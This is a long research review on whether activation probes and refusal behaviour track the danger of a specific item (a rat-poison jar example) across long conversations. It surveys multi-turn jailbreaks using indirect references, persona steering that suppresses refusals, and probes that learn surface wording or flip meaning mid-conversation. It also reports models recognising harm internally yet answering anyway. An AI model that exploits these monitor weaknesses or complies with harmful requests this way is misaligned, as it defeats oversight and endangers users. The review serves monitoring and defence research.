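They tested this more robust probe on two longer conversations. In one, an AI system comes to describe itself as conscious. In the other, it talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The probe's margin stayed roughly the same throughout on general science questions, but became negative on questions about the conversation's subject, such as whether the model has subjective experiences. A researcher who checked the probe only on general questions late in the conversation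 would therefore have concluded that it worked well and missed its failure on the conversation's subject.

Both conversations were existing scripts that the researchers replayed as if Gemma had produced them. When they held a similar conversation about consciousness with the model itself, the result was much the same. In a scripted argument between two AI systems about whether they are conscious, the representations switched back and forth as the speaker changed. This suggests that the representations follow the role the model is playing at that moment, rather than a lasting change in what it treats as true.

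Stories had much less effect than conversations. A science fiction story about a civilization inside the sun hardly changed the margin for questions on that subject, and a story about a conscious language model named Gemma changed it somewhat more. This is mildly reassuring for the kitchen text, which the model reads as a document rather than a conversation in which it has taken a side. The results by model size are less reassuring, because larger models showed stronger reversals. The 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 showed little change, and the 12-billion-parameter version showed somewhat weaker reversals than the largest one.

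### Did the probe fail, or did the model change its answer?

Gemma's answers changed along with its activations. Its accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 77.8 per cent without the conversation to zero after it, while accuracy on general facts fell only from 99 to 95 per cent. One could therefore argue that the direction kept its meaning and that the probe correctly detected that the model now treated different answers as true, at least for the role it was playing.

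If a user and a model have spent an hour pretending that rat poison is a delicacy, a probe's low danger reading at "the first jar" might accurately predict that the model is about to approve the cake, even though the jar is still dangerous. The more troubling case for a researcher is one in which the model still has the correct information and uses it, but the probe gives a low danger reading anyway.

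Some evidence suggests that the correct information survives. Lampinen and colleagues added one exchange to the end of the chakra conversation, in which the user says that the model has been undergoing an evaluation and the model criticises its earlier replies. The margin for the chakra questions then returned a good part of the way to its earlier level. One exchange could hardly have taught the model the facts again, so the model must have retained much of what it needed. The same exchange lowered the margin for general questions, but the model still answered nearly all of them correctly, so in this case the probe's reading changed without a matching change in behaviour.

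The experiments cover only a handful of conversations, most of them quite strange. The main measurements come from the answer token, after the model has received a "Yes" or "No", so they don't show that the model uses this direction to choose its answer. Lampinen and colleagues did not test harmfulness. The closest direction they tested was ethics, and they tested it only on opposite day.

### What this could do to a harm mark

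A change of meaning can't affect the mark stored at "rat poison", but it could affect marks copied to words like "it" and "the first jar", and anything the model works out while answering. A probe could therefore read the danger correctly at the beginning of the text and misread it at the end.

Suppose that in short texts a probe scores later mentions of the poison jar at 2 and of the sugar jar at −2. A long conversation might change these scores in several ways, even if the model still distinguishes the jars perfectly.

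| What the conversation does to the activations | Poison jar | Sugar jar |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | −2 |
| Shifts both jars equally | −1 | −5 |
| Moves the difference between the jars to a new direction | 0 | 0 |
| Reverses the difference | −2 | 2 |

After an equal shift, a probe with its threshold at zero would classify both jars as safe, but a researcher could still identify the poison by comparing their readings. Lampinen and colleagues saw such a shift in the consciousness conversation, where all the answers moved somewhat towards the non-factual side, in addition to the reversal. If the difference between the jars has moved to a new direction, comparing their readings no longer helps, and finding it would require a new probe trained on texts of that length and kind. A reversal is the most dangerous case for a monitor, because the old probe would clearly mark the wrong jar as poisonous.

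A researcher who finds a low reading on page forty could narrow down the cause by training a new probe on late mentions. If the new probe can tell the jars apart, the low reading came from using the old direction. If it can't, the next step is to measure *r*, the attention per token from the later mention to the words about the poison, divided by the attention per token to the filler. A high *r* in some heads would suggest dilution. An *r* near one everywhere would suggest that the model isn't retrieving the information at that mention, either because it can't or because the text doesn't yet require it.

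Activation steering faces the same difficulty as probing. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction that pushed Gemma towards answering "yes" when there was no prior conversation. After the chakra conversation, steering along that direction pushed Gemma towards "no" on questions about chakras. In the consciousness conversation, steering kept its usual effect. So if adding a danger direction at "the first jar" late in a conversation doesn't produce a warning, the model may still be using information about danger there.

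*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) reports that representations of harmfulness shift over a conversation and often don't align with those from single prompts. They also become easier to separate as the conversation goes on. The signal therefore seems to change direction rather than fade, which suggests that a probe trained at the right stage of a conversation could work better than one trained on isolated prompts. But these representations are again of harmfulness in the interaction as a whole. Nobody appears to have tracked the representation of one particular thing's danger through a conversation to see whether its direction changes in the same way.

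## Refusal when a later turn names the danger only indirectly

Researchers can also compare a model's answers instead of studying its activations. A model may refuse a harmful question that names the crucial thing, but answer when a later turn of a conversation calls that thing "it" or only describes it. *CoSafe* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) seems to have been the first paper to test this.

### Direct and indirect questions

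The researchers took 100 harmful questions from each of 14 categories, such as privacy violations and financial crime, and had GPT-4 expand each question into a three-turn conversation. In the last turn, the user asks much the same thing as in the original question, but refers back to something mentioned earlier instead of naming it again. When GPT-4 refused to work with the material, the researchers edited it by hand. They tested five open models of 6 to 8 billion parameters on the direct questions and the 1,400 conversations, and used a separate classifier to label each final response as harmful or not.

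| Model | Harmful responses to direct questions | Harmful responses to indirect questions | "Attack success rate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 34.7% | 53.5% | 31.6% |
| LLaMA2 | 14.5% | 39.4% | 56.0% |
| ChatGLM3 | 7.4% | 13.5% | 15.2% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 15.3% | 13.9% |
| LLaMA3 | 34.9% | 11.0% | 30.5% |

Harmful responses became more common in three models and less common in two. The last column measures something else. GPT-4 scored each response from 1 to 10 for harmlessness, and the researchers counted how often the score dropped when the question became indirect. The most natural reading of their definition is

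attack success rate = questions with a lower score when indirect / all questions

The attack success rate counts the questions on which a model got worse and ignores those on which it got better. If three questions out of ten get worse and five get better, the rate is 30 per cent, even though the model has become safer overall. That would explain how LLaMA3 can have a rate of 30.5 per cent when its harmful responses fell by more than two-thirds. The classifier labelled only 11 per cent of LLaMA3's indirect responses harmful, so at least 19.5 per cent of its questions must have counted as successful attacks even though the responses were labelled harmless. Likewise, LLaMA2's rate was 56 per cent, the most striking number in the paper, but 39.4 per cent of its answers were harmful.

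Yu and colleagues suggest three reasons why the harmful-response rate fell in two models. First, the effect of a conversation varied by category, and in some it made harmful responses rarer. Second, LLaMA3 seems to have refused more, since its helpfulness scores dropped in most categories. Third, a conversation gives the model more context than a single question does, which can make a harmful aim easier to recognise, so spreading a request over several turns does not always hide its aim.

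Mistral's drop of 1.3 percentage points could easily depend on the choice of evaluator. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, applied eight evaluators to the same 1,040 responses from two Llama models. The evaluators counted between 1.9 and 7.7 per cent of the responses as harmful, and two evaluators disagreed about which model was more vulnerable. One of the eight was the scoring prompt from *CoSafe*, the source of the attack success rates. It missed 7 of the 48 responses that a human annotator labelled harmful, and flagged 24 that the annotator did not.

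Yu and colleagues measured harmful-response rates with a classifier that agreed with human annotators on more than 85 per cent of a sample. Classifier error could explain the results for Mistral and perhaps ChatGLM3, but it is much less likely to explain the increase of 25 percentage points in LLaMA2.

### Did the models lose the referent?

The obvious explanation for the increases is that the models failed to work out what the indirect mention referred to. Yu and colleagues tested a relevant remedy on ChatGLM3 and Mistral, telling each model to identify what the mention referred to, rewrite the question accordingly, and only then respond. For comparison, they also tested both models with a *system prompt* (the text that precedes the user's first message) that simply instructed them to give safe responses.

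| Model | Direct question | Indirect question | Indirect, reference spelled out first | Indirect, safety instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM3 | 7.4% | 13.5% | 9.7% | 9.1% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 15.3% | 12.9% | 10.4% |

In ChatGLM3, spelling out the reference closed about 60 per cent of the gap in harmful-response rates between indirect and direct questions, which is what we would expect if a lost referent was part of the problem. But a general safety instruction with no mention of references closed slightly more. If a lost referent were the whole problem, spelling out the reference should have closed the gap completely, and the safety instruction should have had little effect.

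Mistral already gave fewer harmful responses to indirect questions than to direct ones. Spelling out the reference lowered the rate further, so it must have helped in some way other than closing a gap between the two. Perhaps writing out a harmful request in full before answering makes a model more likely to detect what the request is for.

The success of the safety instruction also doesn't rule out that the models had lost track of the referent. A reminder about safety might make a model attend more to dangerous things earlier in the conversation, and so help it find the referent. The remedies weren't tested on LLaMA2 or Alpaca, the two models with the largest increases, so we don't know whether spelling out the reference would have helped them.

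A bigger problem is that the direct question stands alone, while the indirect question comes at the end of a conversation. LLaMA2 may therefore have given more harmful responses because of the indirect mention or because of the earlier turns. To separate these causes, researchers would need a third version that keeps the conversation but restores the name in the final question.

Yu and colleagues checked 50 conversations and found that GPT-4's rewriting had changed the final question's meaning or made it less aggressive in three of them. Weaker questions should lead to fewer harmful responses, so this can't explain the increases, and it probably affected too few conversations to explain LLaMA3's large fall.

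The conversations are also short, averaging about ten sentences. The referent is therefore never far from the question, so the results are little evidence of how models handle a jar last mentioned forty pages earlier. The referent is not always dangerous, either. In a request to insult someone, "that person" is the potential victim, and the model needs the referent to understand the request rather than to recall a hazard. *CoSafe* therefore tests whether models connect scattered information about a harmful request, which is broader than whether they keep a harm mark on one entity.

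### Newer tests

*SafeDialBench* (Cao, Jing and colleagues, 2025) includes seven ways of leading a model towards a harmful answer over 3 to 10 turns. One is indirect reference, in which neutral descriptions and pronouns gradually replace the open statement of a harmful aim. It succeeded in 22 per cent of cases with Qwen2.5-7B, 29 per cent with Mistral-7B, 35 per cent with Llama-3.1-8B and 46 per cent with GPT-4o. The most effective of the seven methods succeeded in 69 to 81 per cent.

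These numbers are weak evidence for Cao and colleagues' inference that recent safety improvements have partly dealt with attacks based on coreference, though the inference may be true. They show only that other methods worked better on the same models, not whether indirect reference has become less effective. GPT-4o's 46 per cent also can't be compared with LLaMA2's 39.4 per cent in *CoSafe*, because the scoring here was strict. Another model rated every response from 1 to 10, the lowest rating became the conversation's rating, and any rating below 7 counted as a success for the attacker.

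None of these models is current, and no published study appears to have compared direct and indirect versions of the same harmful requests on the leading models of late 2026. Tests with everyday hazards are more recent, and they are in some ways closer to the kitchen example because the user means no harm.

In *CURATe* (2024), the user begins by sharing four personal facts, the first of which (a severe allergy, for example) matters for safety. Later turns test whether the model takes that fact into account. This can be harder than resolving "the first jar", because a request for a restaurant recommendation needn't mention the allergy, and the model then has to infer that it is relevant.

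*Before You Continue* (2026) runs a similar test with rules that depend on time. In one example, the user is supposed to be fasting, and a model answers their latest question well but fails to remind them not to drink. The benchmark also includes requests that comply with the rule, so a model can't do well by always giving a warning. *CoSafe* has no such control, so a model that refused every final question would have got a perfect safety score.

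Some assistants fail because the software around the model has lost the information. *Will My Assistant Remember My Allergy?* (2026) used 100 conversations of 30 rounds, in which the user mentions facts like a drug allergy in passing. To save memory, the software compressed the model's cache of keys and values before the final question. When compression ran without access to that question, recall of the facts collapsed completely with every method tested. If the software deletes the keys and values computed at "rat poison", no later token can retrieve a mark of danger stored in them.

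Other assistants keep notes outside the model. *MedMemoryBench* (2026) tested one such system, Letta, on questions where a patient's earlier medical information affected what was safe. Letta answered 60 of 87 correctly. The 27 failures may have come from the notes, the search through them, or the model's use of the retrieved notes, so they are weak evidence about the model's own representations.

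### Do more turns mean fewer refusals?

If conversations made models less likely to refuse regardless of how the users referred to things, reference wouldn't be needed to explain *CoSafe*'s increases. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) provide a rough check in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*. They used AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for models that can act through tools such as email or web search. They measured how often eight models refused in a single exchange, and how often the models ended in a refusal when they could work on the task over many turns.

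Refusal rates in a single exchange and over several turns differed by 6.3 percentage points on average. Four models refused more over several turns and four refused less. Much of the average comes from Llama-3.1-8B, which refused 7.5 per cent of tasks in a single exchange and 31.6 per cent over several turns. Without it, the average is 3.8 points. The models mostly refused the same tasks in both settings, with a correlation of 0.817 across tasks.

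So extra turns don't seem to weaken refusal by themselves. But most of the turns here are the model's own steps in a task the user has already stated, whereas in *CoSafe* the user reveals the aim over the course of a conversation. Rodríguez and colleagues also caution that the two settings differed in their prompts and tools, so this wasn't a controlled comparison. And a model that completed several harmful steps before it stopped would still count as refusing, which might inflate the multi-turn refusal rate.

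A conversation can change a model's internal signals even when it has no consistent effect on refusals. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) found that probes tended to classify the same response as less harmful when more of the conversation preceded it. The same results could occur if the probed direction changed meaning during the conversation, as in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments.

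### Recognising the danger too late

Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness and refusal have separate directions in a model's activations, so a model can find the right referent, recognise the danger and still not refuse. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the same two signals in the model's response, averaging activations over the first 32 tokens of each response. They took the difference between harmful and harmless responses as the harmfulness direction, and the difference between refusals and harmful responses as the refusal direction.

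They then examined three kinds of disguised harmful request that Llama-3.1-8B had answered. At the end of the prompt, the first kind produced a strong harmfulness signal and a weak refusal signal, the second produced the reverse, and the third produced weak signals for both. While the model was writing its answer, both signals were present for all three kinds, though only moderately for the third.

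Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognises harmful content as it produces it, even if it did not recognise the request as harmful, and that the refusal signal then comes too late to change the course of the answer. The first conclusion needs some caution, because a direction computed from harmful answers may respond to the harmful words in them without the model having reassessed what it is doing.

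The request that produced a strong refusal signal before the answer began is also a problem for the second part. The model answered it anyway, so a late signal can't be the only reason the model fails to refuse.

Still, when a reference is indirect, the danger may become prominent only when the model names the dangerous thing, which can be after it has agreed to help. For example, if someone asks whether what is in the first jar can go in a cake and the model begins "Yes, you can add the rat poison", it has said yes before naming the poison. This is an inference, since Chua and colleagues did not test indirect references.

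They did try to repair the weak connection between the two signals. Their training method penalises the model when either signal is too weak on a harmful request. If *h* and *f* are the strengths of the harmfulness and refusal signals, and *m* is the strength they should reach, then

penalty = max(0, *m* − *h*) + max(0, *m* − *f*)

With *m* at 0.5, a request that gives *h* = 0.6 and *f* = 0.1 has a penalty of 0.4, all of it from the refusal signal. The method applies this penalty both at the end of the prompt and during the response. It reduced the average success rate of four kinds of attack by a factor of 4.67 in Llama-3.1-8B and 4.75 in Qwen-2.5-7B, without making the models refuse more harmless requests. But the training also taught the models to explicitly refuse harmful requests, so the drop in attack success alone doesn't show that the connection between the signals was responsible.

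### Recognising the danger and answering anyway

Rodríguez and colleagues' main experiments show that a model can refuse less often while its harmfulness signal remains readable. They gave models the same harmful requests with and without tools. Llama-3.1-8B refused 94.1 per cent of the requests when it had to answer in prose, but 9.6 per cent when it had tools and an instruction to use them. Yet a harmfulness direction computed from the prose prompts still distinguished harmful from harmless requests in the prompts with tools. Its scores ranged from 76 to 91 across the eight models, where guessing would score 50.

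Models with tools refused less often than models without them at the same reading on the harmfulness direction. The difference was largest for requests with relatively low readings. The models behaved as if having tools raised the level of harmfulness at which they refuse. The researchers used another model to identify refusals in prose but checked directly for harmful tool calls, so some of the gap may come from the measurement. If a long, friendly conversation raised this threshold in the same way, a model could still represent the first jar as dangerous when it reached the question, yet not act on it.

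Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, suggest that a model may also fail to refuse because of the character it is playing. They computed a direction for a compliant persona by comparing the model's activations under instructions to be compliant with those under opposite instructions. Adding this direction at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B reduced the refusal rate on 313 harmful prompts from 97.4 to 1.6 per cent. In Qwen2.5-7B, the rate fell from 69.0 to 31.9 per cent.

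To find out where this happened, they tried to bring the refusals back in Llama.

| What the researchers did after making the model compliant | Refusals |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 1.6% |
| Added the refusal direction at layer 14 | 2.6% |
| Added the refusal direction at layer 22 | 42.8% |
| Removed the persona direction at layer 18 | 1.9% |
| Removed the persona direction at layer 20 | 96.8% |
| Removed the persona direction at layer 22 | 85.9% |
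| Removed the persona direction at layer 24 | 49.8% |
| Removed a random direction at layer 22 | 1.6% |

Zhong and Li argue that the model still computes that it should refuse, but that the persona stops it from expressing the refusal in later layers. Strengthening refusal before the persona takes effect does almost nothing, while strengthening it afterwards helps.

The most impressive number in the table, 96.8 per cent, is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers added and removed the persona direction at the same layer, layer 20, and so were mostly undoing their own intervention. The failure at layer 18 is also expected, since they had not yet added anything at that point. The result at layer 22 is more informative. Two layers had processed the altered activations by then, and removing the persona direction still restored most refusals, while removing a random direction restored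 none.

Making Llama compliant also damaged its output. Of its responses, 42.2 per cent were answers and 56.2 per cent were incoherent or otherwise degenerate, so fewer refusals often meant more nonsense rather than more harmful help. With refusal strengthened at layer 14, one evaluator classified 98.1 per cent of responses as unsafe, while another counted only 0.8 per cent as successful attacks. This is an extreme case of the problem Wan and colleagues describe.

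Zhong and Li produced the compliant persona artificially and used single prompts, so they don't show that an ordinary conversation produces it too. But such a persona is a plausible alternative to the explanation that the model loses track of the referent. After several turns of friendly help, a model may have settled into a role in which it goes along with whatever comes next. It could then identify correctly what the word "it" refers to and still answer.

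### Telling the explanations apart

These explanations make different predictions about the kitchen. Suppose that after a long conversation about the two jars, a model wrongly approves putting the contents of the first jar in a cake. We could rerun the conversation and change only the last question.

| What went wrong | "What is in the first jar?" | "Can the rat poison go in the cake?" |
|---|---|---|
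| The model didn't find the referent | wrong or unsure | warns the user |
| The model recognised the danger only while answering | rat poison | warns the user |
| The model recognised the danger but its role or threshold prevented a warning | rat poison | approves |

*CoSafe* doesn't include a version of the last question that names the poison. Without it, we can't tell whether LLaMA2 lost track of what the question referred to or had become more compliant by then.

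The question about the jar's contents is a less certain guide because it directly prompts the model to look up the contents, which the question about the cake does only implicitly. A model could correctly answer "rat poison" even if it hadn't retrieved the poison when the user asked about the cake. Similarly, Zhou and colleagues' agents failed to act on hazards that they could recognise when asked.

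## Reading from activations which entity is dangerous

We can check what a model has represented by reading its activations, without asking it another question. But most of the probes described so far give a single number, which can't show that the poison is in the blue jar rather than the green one.

### Probes that output statements

In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) built probes that output a list of statements, or *propositions*, such as LivesIn(Greg, Peru). They studied Tulu-2-13b, a 40-layer model, using short texts about two people, each with a country, an occupation and a food they like.

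The method starts with a separate probe for each type of word. The country probe has one vector for each of 16 countries. It computes the dot product of a token's activation with each vector and returns the country with the highest result, or nothing if every result is below a threshold. Similar probes find names, foods and occupations.

The next step is to work out which country belongs to which person. For this, the researchers use the binding labels that Feng and Steinhardt had found, and compute how well the labels at two tokens match:

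match(s, t) = zₛᵀ U S² Uᵀ zₜ

Here zₛ and zₜ are the activations at the two tokens. U picks out 50 of the activation's 5,120 dimensions, and S gives more weight to the dimensions that affect binding most. The method assigns each country, food and occupation to the name it matches best.

To find the 50 dimensions, the researchers moved the labels of two people to their midpoint, and did the same for the labels of two countries. The model then gave the right answer about who lived where a probability of about 0.5, no better than chance. The researchers calculated which pairs of small changes, one at a person and one at a country, would raise that probability again. When they swapped only these 50 dimensions between two people, the model's answers about where the two lived were swapped too.

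They trained the probes on simple template sentences and tested them on short stories that GPT-3.5 wrote from the same facts, and on Spanish translations of the stories. The table compares the probes with asking the model directly. "Overlap" is the number of propositions in both the correct list and the output, divided by the number in at least one of them. If the output gets one of six propositions wrong, the whole list counts as wrong, but the overlap is still 5/7, or 0.71.

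| Text | Probes: whole list right | Probes: overlap | Asking: whole list right | Asking: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 97% | 0.99 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Stories | 55% | 0.90 | 93% | 0.98 |
| Spanish stories | 26% | 0.78 | 40% | 0.78 |
| Templates after "Always answer the opposite." | 98% | 0.99 | 7% | 0.49 |
| Stories after the same instruction | 55% | 0.90 | 4% | 0.48 |
| Spanish stories, model trained to answer them wrongly | 9% | 0.68 | 0% | 0.00 |

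When 50 random dimensions replaced the binding dimensions, the overlap on templates fell to 0.33. Probes that found all six attributes but assigned half of them to the wrong person would be expected to score this, so the binding dimensions are what match attributes to people.

### Right inside, wrong in the answer

The last three rows matter most for monitoring. An instruction to answer the opposite ruined the model's answers but left the probes' output unchanged. Lampinen and colleagues' "opposite day" instruction, by contrast, reversed their probe for correct answers. The results probably differ because Lampinen and colleagues read the activations at the answer, whereas Feng and colleagues read them at the words that state the facts. Feng and colleagues' instruction came before those words and could have changed their activations, but it evidently changed them very little.

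For the last row, the researchers fine-tuned the model to answer questions about Spanish texts wrongly, as an attacker might before others use it. It then gave no correct answers. The probes still found most of the propositions, but they produced a fully correct list for only 9 per cent of the texts, down from 26 per cent before fine-tuning.

A third test used texts that state the genders of two people with stereotypically male or female jobs. Both the model's answers and the probes were less accurate when the text went against the stereotype, but the drop was smaller for the probes. Some of the bias therefore seems to affect the binding itself. If a model is biased towards placing poison under the sink, it might bind the poison to the wrong jar, and a probe that read the binding correctly would also pick out the wrong jar.

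None of these texts mentioned anything dangerous. If the results extend to the kitchen example, a monitor could output Contains(blue jar, rat poison) while the model tells the user that the cake will be fine. The monitor would still need a list of dangerous substances to raise an alarm, so the knowledge that rat poison is dangerous would come from the list. The output would show that the model had bound the contents to the jar, but not that it had marked the jar as dangerous.

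### "The former" and "the latter"

One test used indirect references. After "Greg lives in Peru. Laura lives in Italy", the text continues "The former likes cheese, whereas the latter likes spinach." The label at "the former" matched Greg's and the label at "the latter" matched Laura's, even when the text mentioned "the latter" first. "The first jar" is a similar kind of reference, so it may well carry the blue jar's label. A monitor could then connect the phrase to the jar, and the jar to the poison, even if the activation at "the first jar" contained nothing about danger.

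That evidence comes from plots of a couple of sentences, and a larger test was less encouraging. When the text introduced Alice and Bob and then gave Bob's country before Alice's, the probes got both countries right only 44 per cent of the time. Random pairing would give 25 per cent, and pairing by order alone would give zero. In most of the failures, the probes assigned both countries to the same person. Requiring them to assign the countries to different people raised accuracy to 76 per cent. A rule like that would be reasonable for two jars with one substance each, but not for a cupboard in which two jars might both hold poison.

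Putting a phrase such as "a dedicated advocate who cultivates rare plants" between a name and its country did no harm, though that phrase is far shorter than pages of recipes. The number of entities is a bigger difficulty. With three people, the match score did not clearly separate the second from the third. Exchanging the 50 dimensions between those two people still swapped their countries, so the score seems noisier than the information the model uses.

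### A readable list of concepts

A propositional probe also can't find a substance that is missing from its lists, so the monitor will miss antifreeze if nobody thought to include it. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that probing for propositions is far from open-ended, and that combining probes for separate words only partly solves this.

In 2026, Gurnee and colleagues proposed a more open-ended approach based on what they call the *verbalizable workspace*. For each token in the vocabulary, they computed a direction in the residual stream that, on average, raises the model's output score for that token. The tokens whose directions are most active at a given point in a text form a readable list of concepts, which nobody has to choose beforehand. The workspace accounts for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance in activations.

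A list of concepts doesn't show how they are related. It would be the same whether a model was planning to deceive its user or the user was planning to deceive the model. Dawlah and colleagues therefore tested whether the workspace also contains roles, meaning who acts and who is acted on. They used sentences like "The doctor treated the nurse" and varied the grammar and word order so that neither would reveal the roles. They then trained linear probes to identify the roles from the activation at the end of each sentence, a task on which guessing scores 0.50.

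| What the probe could use | Accuracy in three models |
|---|---|
| The full residual stream | 0.975–0.989 |
| The residual stream without the workspace | 0.949–0.984 |
| A random part of it, as small as the workspace | 0.589–0.643 |
| The workspace | 0.573–0.587 |

The random part is a control for size, since any small part of an activation holds less information than the whole. The workspace did slightly worse than the random part in all three models, so the workspace's small size can't explain the result. More flexible probes gave the same order.

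The near-perfect figures for the full residual stream come from probes that had seen the same pair of people in training. When probes were trained on two pairs, such as doctor and nurse, and tested on a third, accuracy at the end of the sentence fell to 0.283, well below guessing. At the person's own token, the full residual stream scored 0.594 to 0.644 on new pairs, and in one model the random part did considerably better. Roles are clearly in the residual stream, but these probes did not find a direction for them that works for every pair. A monitor trained on jars of rat poison and sugar might need new training for bottles of bleach and vinegar.

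### Pushing and removing

Dawlah and colleagues also tried to change the roles by pushing activations along the direction they had fitted for a role. For comparison, they pushed equally hard along a random direction, a direction fitted to scrambled training data, and the direction for a person who did not appear in the sentence, such as a chef. The last comparison is the most informative, because the chef has no role to change. In the largest Gemma model, quadrupling the strength of the push increased its effect on the binding score more than tenfold, but the effect of the chef's direction grew about as much, so the increase is not good evidence that the push changed the roles.

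One weakness in this evidence is that the edits may have been too weak, or made in the wrong place, to affect the binding. When the researchers checked their editing method by trying to turn one person into another inside the workspace, it barely changed any model's answers.

Their last experiment removed the workspace's ten most active directions at the person's token. Removing anything might damage a model in general, so they compared the loss on questions about roles with the loss on questions about which person fits a professional cue:

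binding damage = share of the role margin lost − share of the cue margin lost

The margin is the model's preference for the right answer over the wrong one. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, removing the workspace damaged this margin by 0.275, compared with 0.006 for removing a random part of the same size, and lowered accuracy on roles from 99 to 74 per cent. Two other versions of the workspace gave similar results. Removing the directions at the end of the sentence had no effect.

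Qwen3.6-27B showed no such damage. Gemma-3-12B showed some at the person's token, but its answers to the cue questions also got worse, so the researchers could not attribute the damage to binding. Gemma-3-27B-IT is the only one of the three trained to follow instructions and is larger than the other Gemma model, either of which might explain the difference. The result doesn't necessarily conflict with the probes' failure, because the workspace at "doctor" could contain something the model needs to assign a role without containing the role itself.

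### "Poison", but whose?

The kitchen text could put the poison in the blue jar and the sugar in the green one, or the reverse. Both versions mention blue, green, poison and sugar. If the workspace treats contents as it treats roles, a monitor that reads it would produce much the same list for both versions, including "poison". The monitor could warn that the text involves something toxic, but it could not stop the model from recommending the wrong jar. To prevent that mistake, its operators would have to block advice about both jars, so the user would get no help with the sugar.

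The workspace covers the whole vocabulary but doesn't pair concepts with entities, while propositional probes pair them only for words on their lists. One could combine the two methods by using the workspace to detect an unexpected word such as "antifreeze", then comparing the binding label at that word with the labels at the jars. This would require knowing in advance to look for jars, but not for antifreeze.

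### Probes that learn words and phrasing

Alternatively, researchers can probe directly for danger, which requires no list of substances. But such a probe may be detecting something else. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models to separate harmful from harmless prompts. The probes were right more than 98 per cent of the time on new prompts from the same collections, but detected only between 0 and 43 per cent of the harmful prompts in two other collections.

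Three further tests suggest what the probes had learned:

- A simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well on the original collections, usually scoring above 95 per cent.
- The researchers had GPT-4o replace the dangerous words in harmful prompts with harmless ones and keep the sentence structure, so that a request to make a weapon became a request to make bread. The probes recognised only 8 to 37 per cent of these as harmless. When GPT-4o also rephrased them, the probes recognised 83 to 100 per cent.
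- On harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running computer program), the probes raised false alarms 40 to 80 per cent of the time.

So the probes responded to alarming words and to phrasing typical of harmful requests, even when the request was innocent.

Wang and colleagues conclude that this is inherent to probing, which goes further than their evidence. They tried several kinds of classifier, but trained all of them on data where wording alone could separate the two classes, so nothing in the training discouraged the classifiers from relying on it. They also found that the models themselves classified 96.5 to 100 per cent of prompts correctly when asked, and take this to mean that the models understand harmfulness and the probes fail to use that understanding. That may be true, but they asked only about the original prompts, not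 the versions with the dangerous words replaced, so the models could have relied on some of the same cues.

### Replies and remedies

Later researchers trained or tested probes on prompts whose words don't give the answer away. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, used a collection that pairs harmless prompts with harmful ones containing the same alarming words. The probes' AUC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than that of the best text-only classifier, so they detect something beyond vocabulary. On prompts from other sources, the advantage ranged from 0.03 to 0.20, and the probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

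*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) used a stricter comparison, with 70 pairs of requests on the same topic, one harmful and one legitimate. Probes trained on ordinary datasets had an AUC of at least 0.996 on broad test data but only 0.701 to 0.860 on these pairs. With thresholds chosen beforehand, they flagged 94 to 100 per cent of the harmful requests but also 69 to 99 per cent of the legitimate ones. The harmful request still scored higher than the legitimate one in 83 to 93 per cent of pairs. The probes were much better at comparing two similar texts than at judging one text against a fixed threshold, which is a good reason to look for harm marks by comparison.

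Training on matched pairs also helps. In the three models where Schwarz tried it, probes trained this way recovered the distinction. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) reports a similar improvement for probes that detect instructions hidden in material an AI agent reads. Adding "clean twins", identical texts without the hidden instruction, to the training data cut false alarms on such twins from 59 to 17 per cent. These results suggest that probes can learn more than surface patterns.

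David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tried another remedy. They added an instruction to classify the input after the user's message and applied a probe to the activation at the end of the instruction. This improved detection on unfamiliar datasets by up to about 4 AUC points. Surprisingly, it worked as well with the class names "A" and "B" as with "malicious" and "benign". David and Fomin don't claim that their probe detects true harmfulness.

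This remedy has two drawbacks for finding a harm mark. The instruction asks the model for a judgment, so a danger reading at the end of the instruction could come from a lookup that the instruction caused. The instruction also can't change the activation at "the first jar" on page ten, which comes before it.

### The two-jar contrast

A test for harm marks needs texts with the same words and different bindings. Call the blue jar A and the green jar B. In one version of the text, A holds rat poison and B holds sugar, and in the other version the contents are exchanged. After each version, the user asks about one of the jars. Let h_ij be the reading on a harmfulness probe when jar i is poisonous and the question is about jar j. With invented readings:

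| | Question about A | Question about B |
|---|---|---|
| Poison in A | h_AA = 2.0 | h_AB = 0.6 |
| Poison in B | h_BA = 0.4 | h_BB = 1.8 |

The contrast compares the cases where the question is about the poisonous jar with those where it isn't:

contrast = (h_AA + h_BB − h_AB − h_BA) / 2 = (2.0 + 1.8 − 0.6 − 0.4) / 2 = 1.4

To see what this removes, suppose that each reading is a sum:

h_ij = c + p_i + q_j + m × [i = j]

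Here c is the general level of alarm in a text that mentions poison, p_i is the effect of which jar the poison is in, and q_j is the effect of which jar the question is about. The bracket is 1 if the question is about the poisonous jar and 0 otherwise, so m is the part of the signal that is specific to the poisonous jar. In the contrast, c and every p and q are added as often as they are subtracted, so they cancel out and leave m. A purely context-wide signal has an m of zero, however strong it is. A probe that has only learned the word "poison" also has an m of zero, because all four cases contain it.

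Dawlah and colleagues give a real example of the same arithmetic. They measured how much higher a model scored "doctor" than "lawyer" when asked who treated someone.

| Sentence | Preference for "doctor" |
|---|---|
| The doctor treated the lawyer. | 8.75 |
| The lawyer was treated by the doctor. | 8.37 |
| The doctor was treated by the lawyer. | −1.00 |
| The lawyer treated the doctor. | −2.38 |

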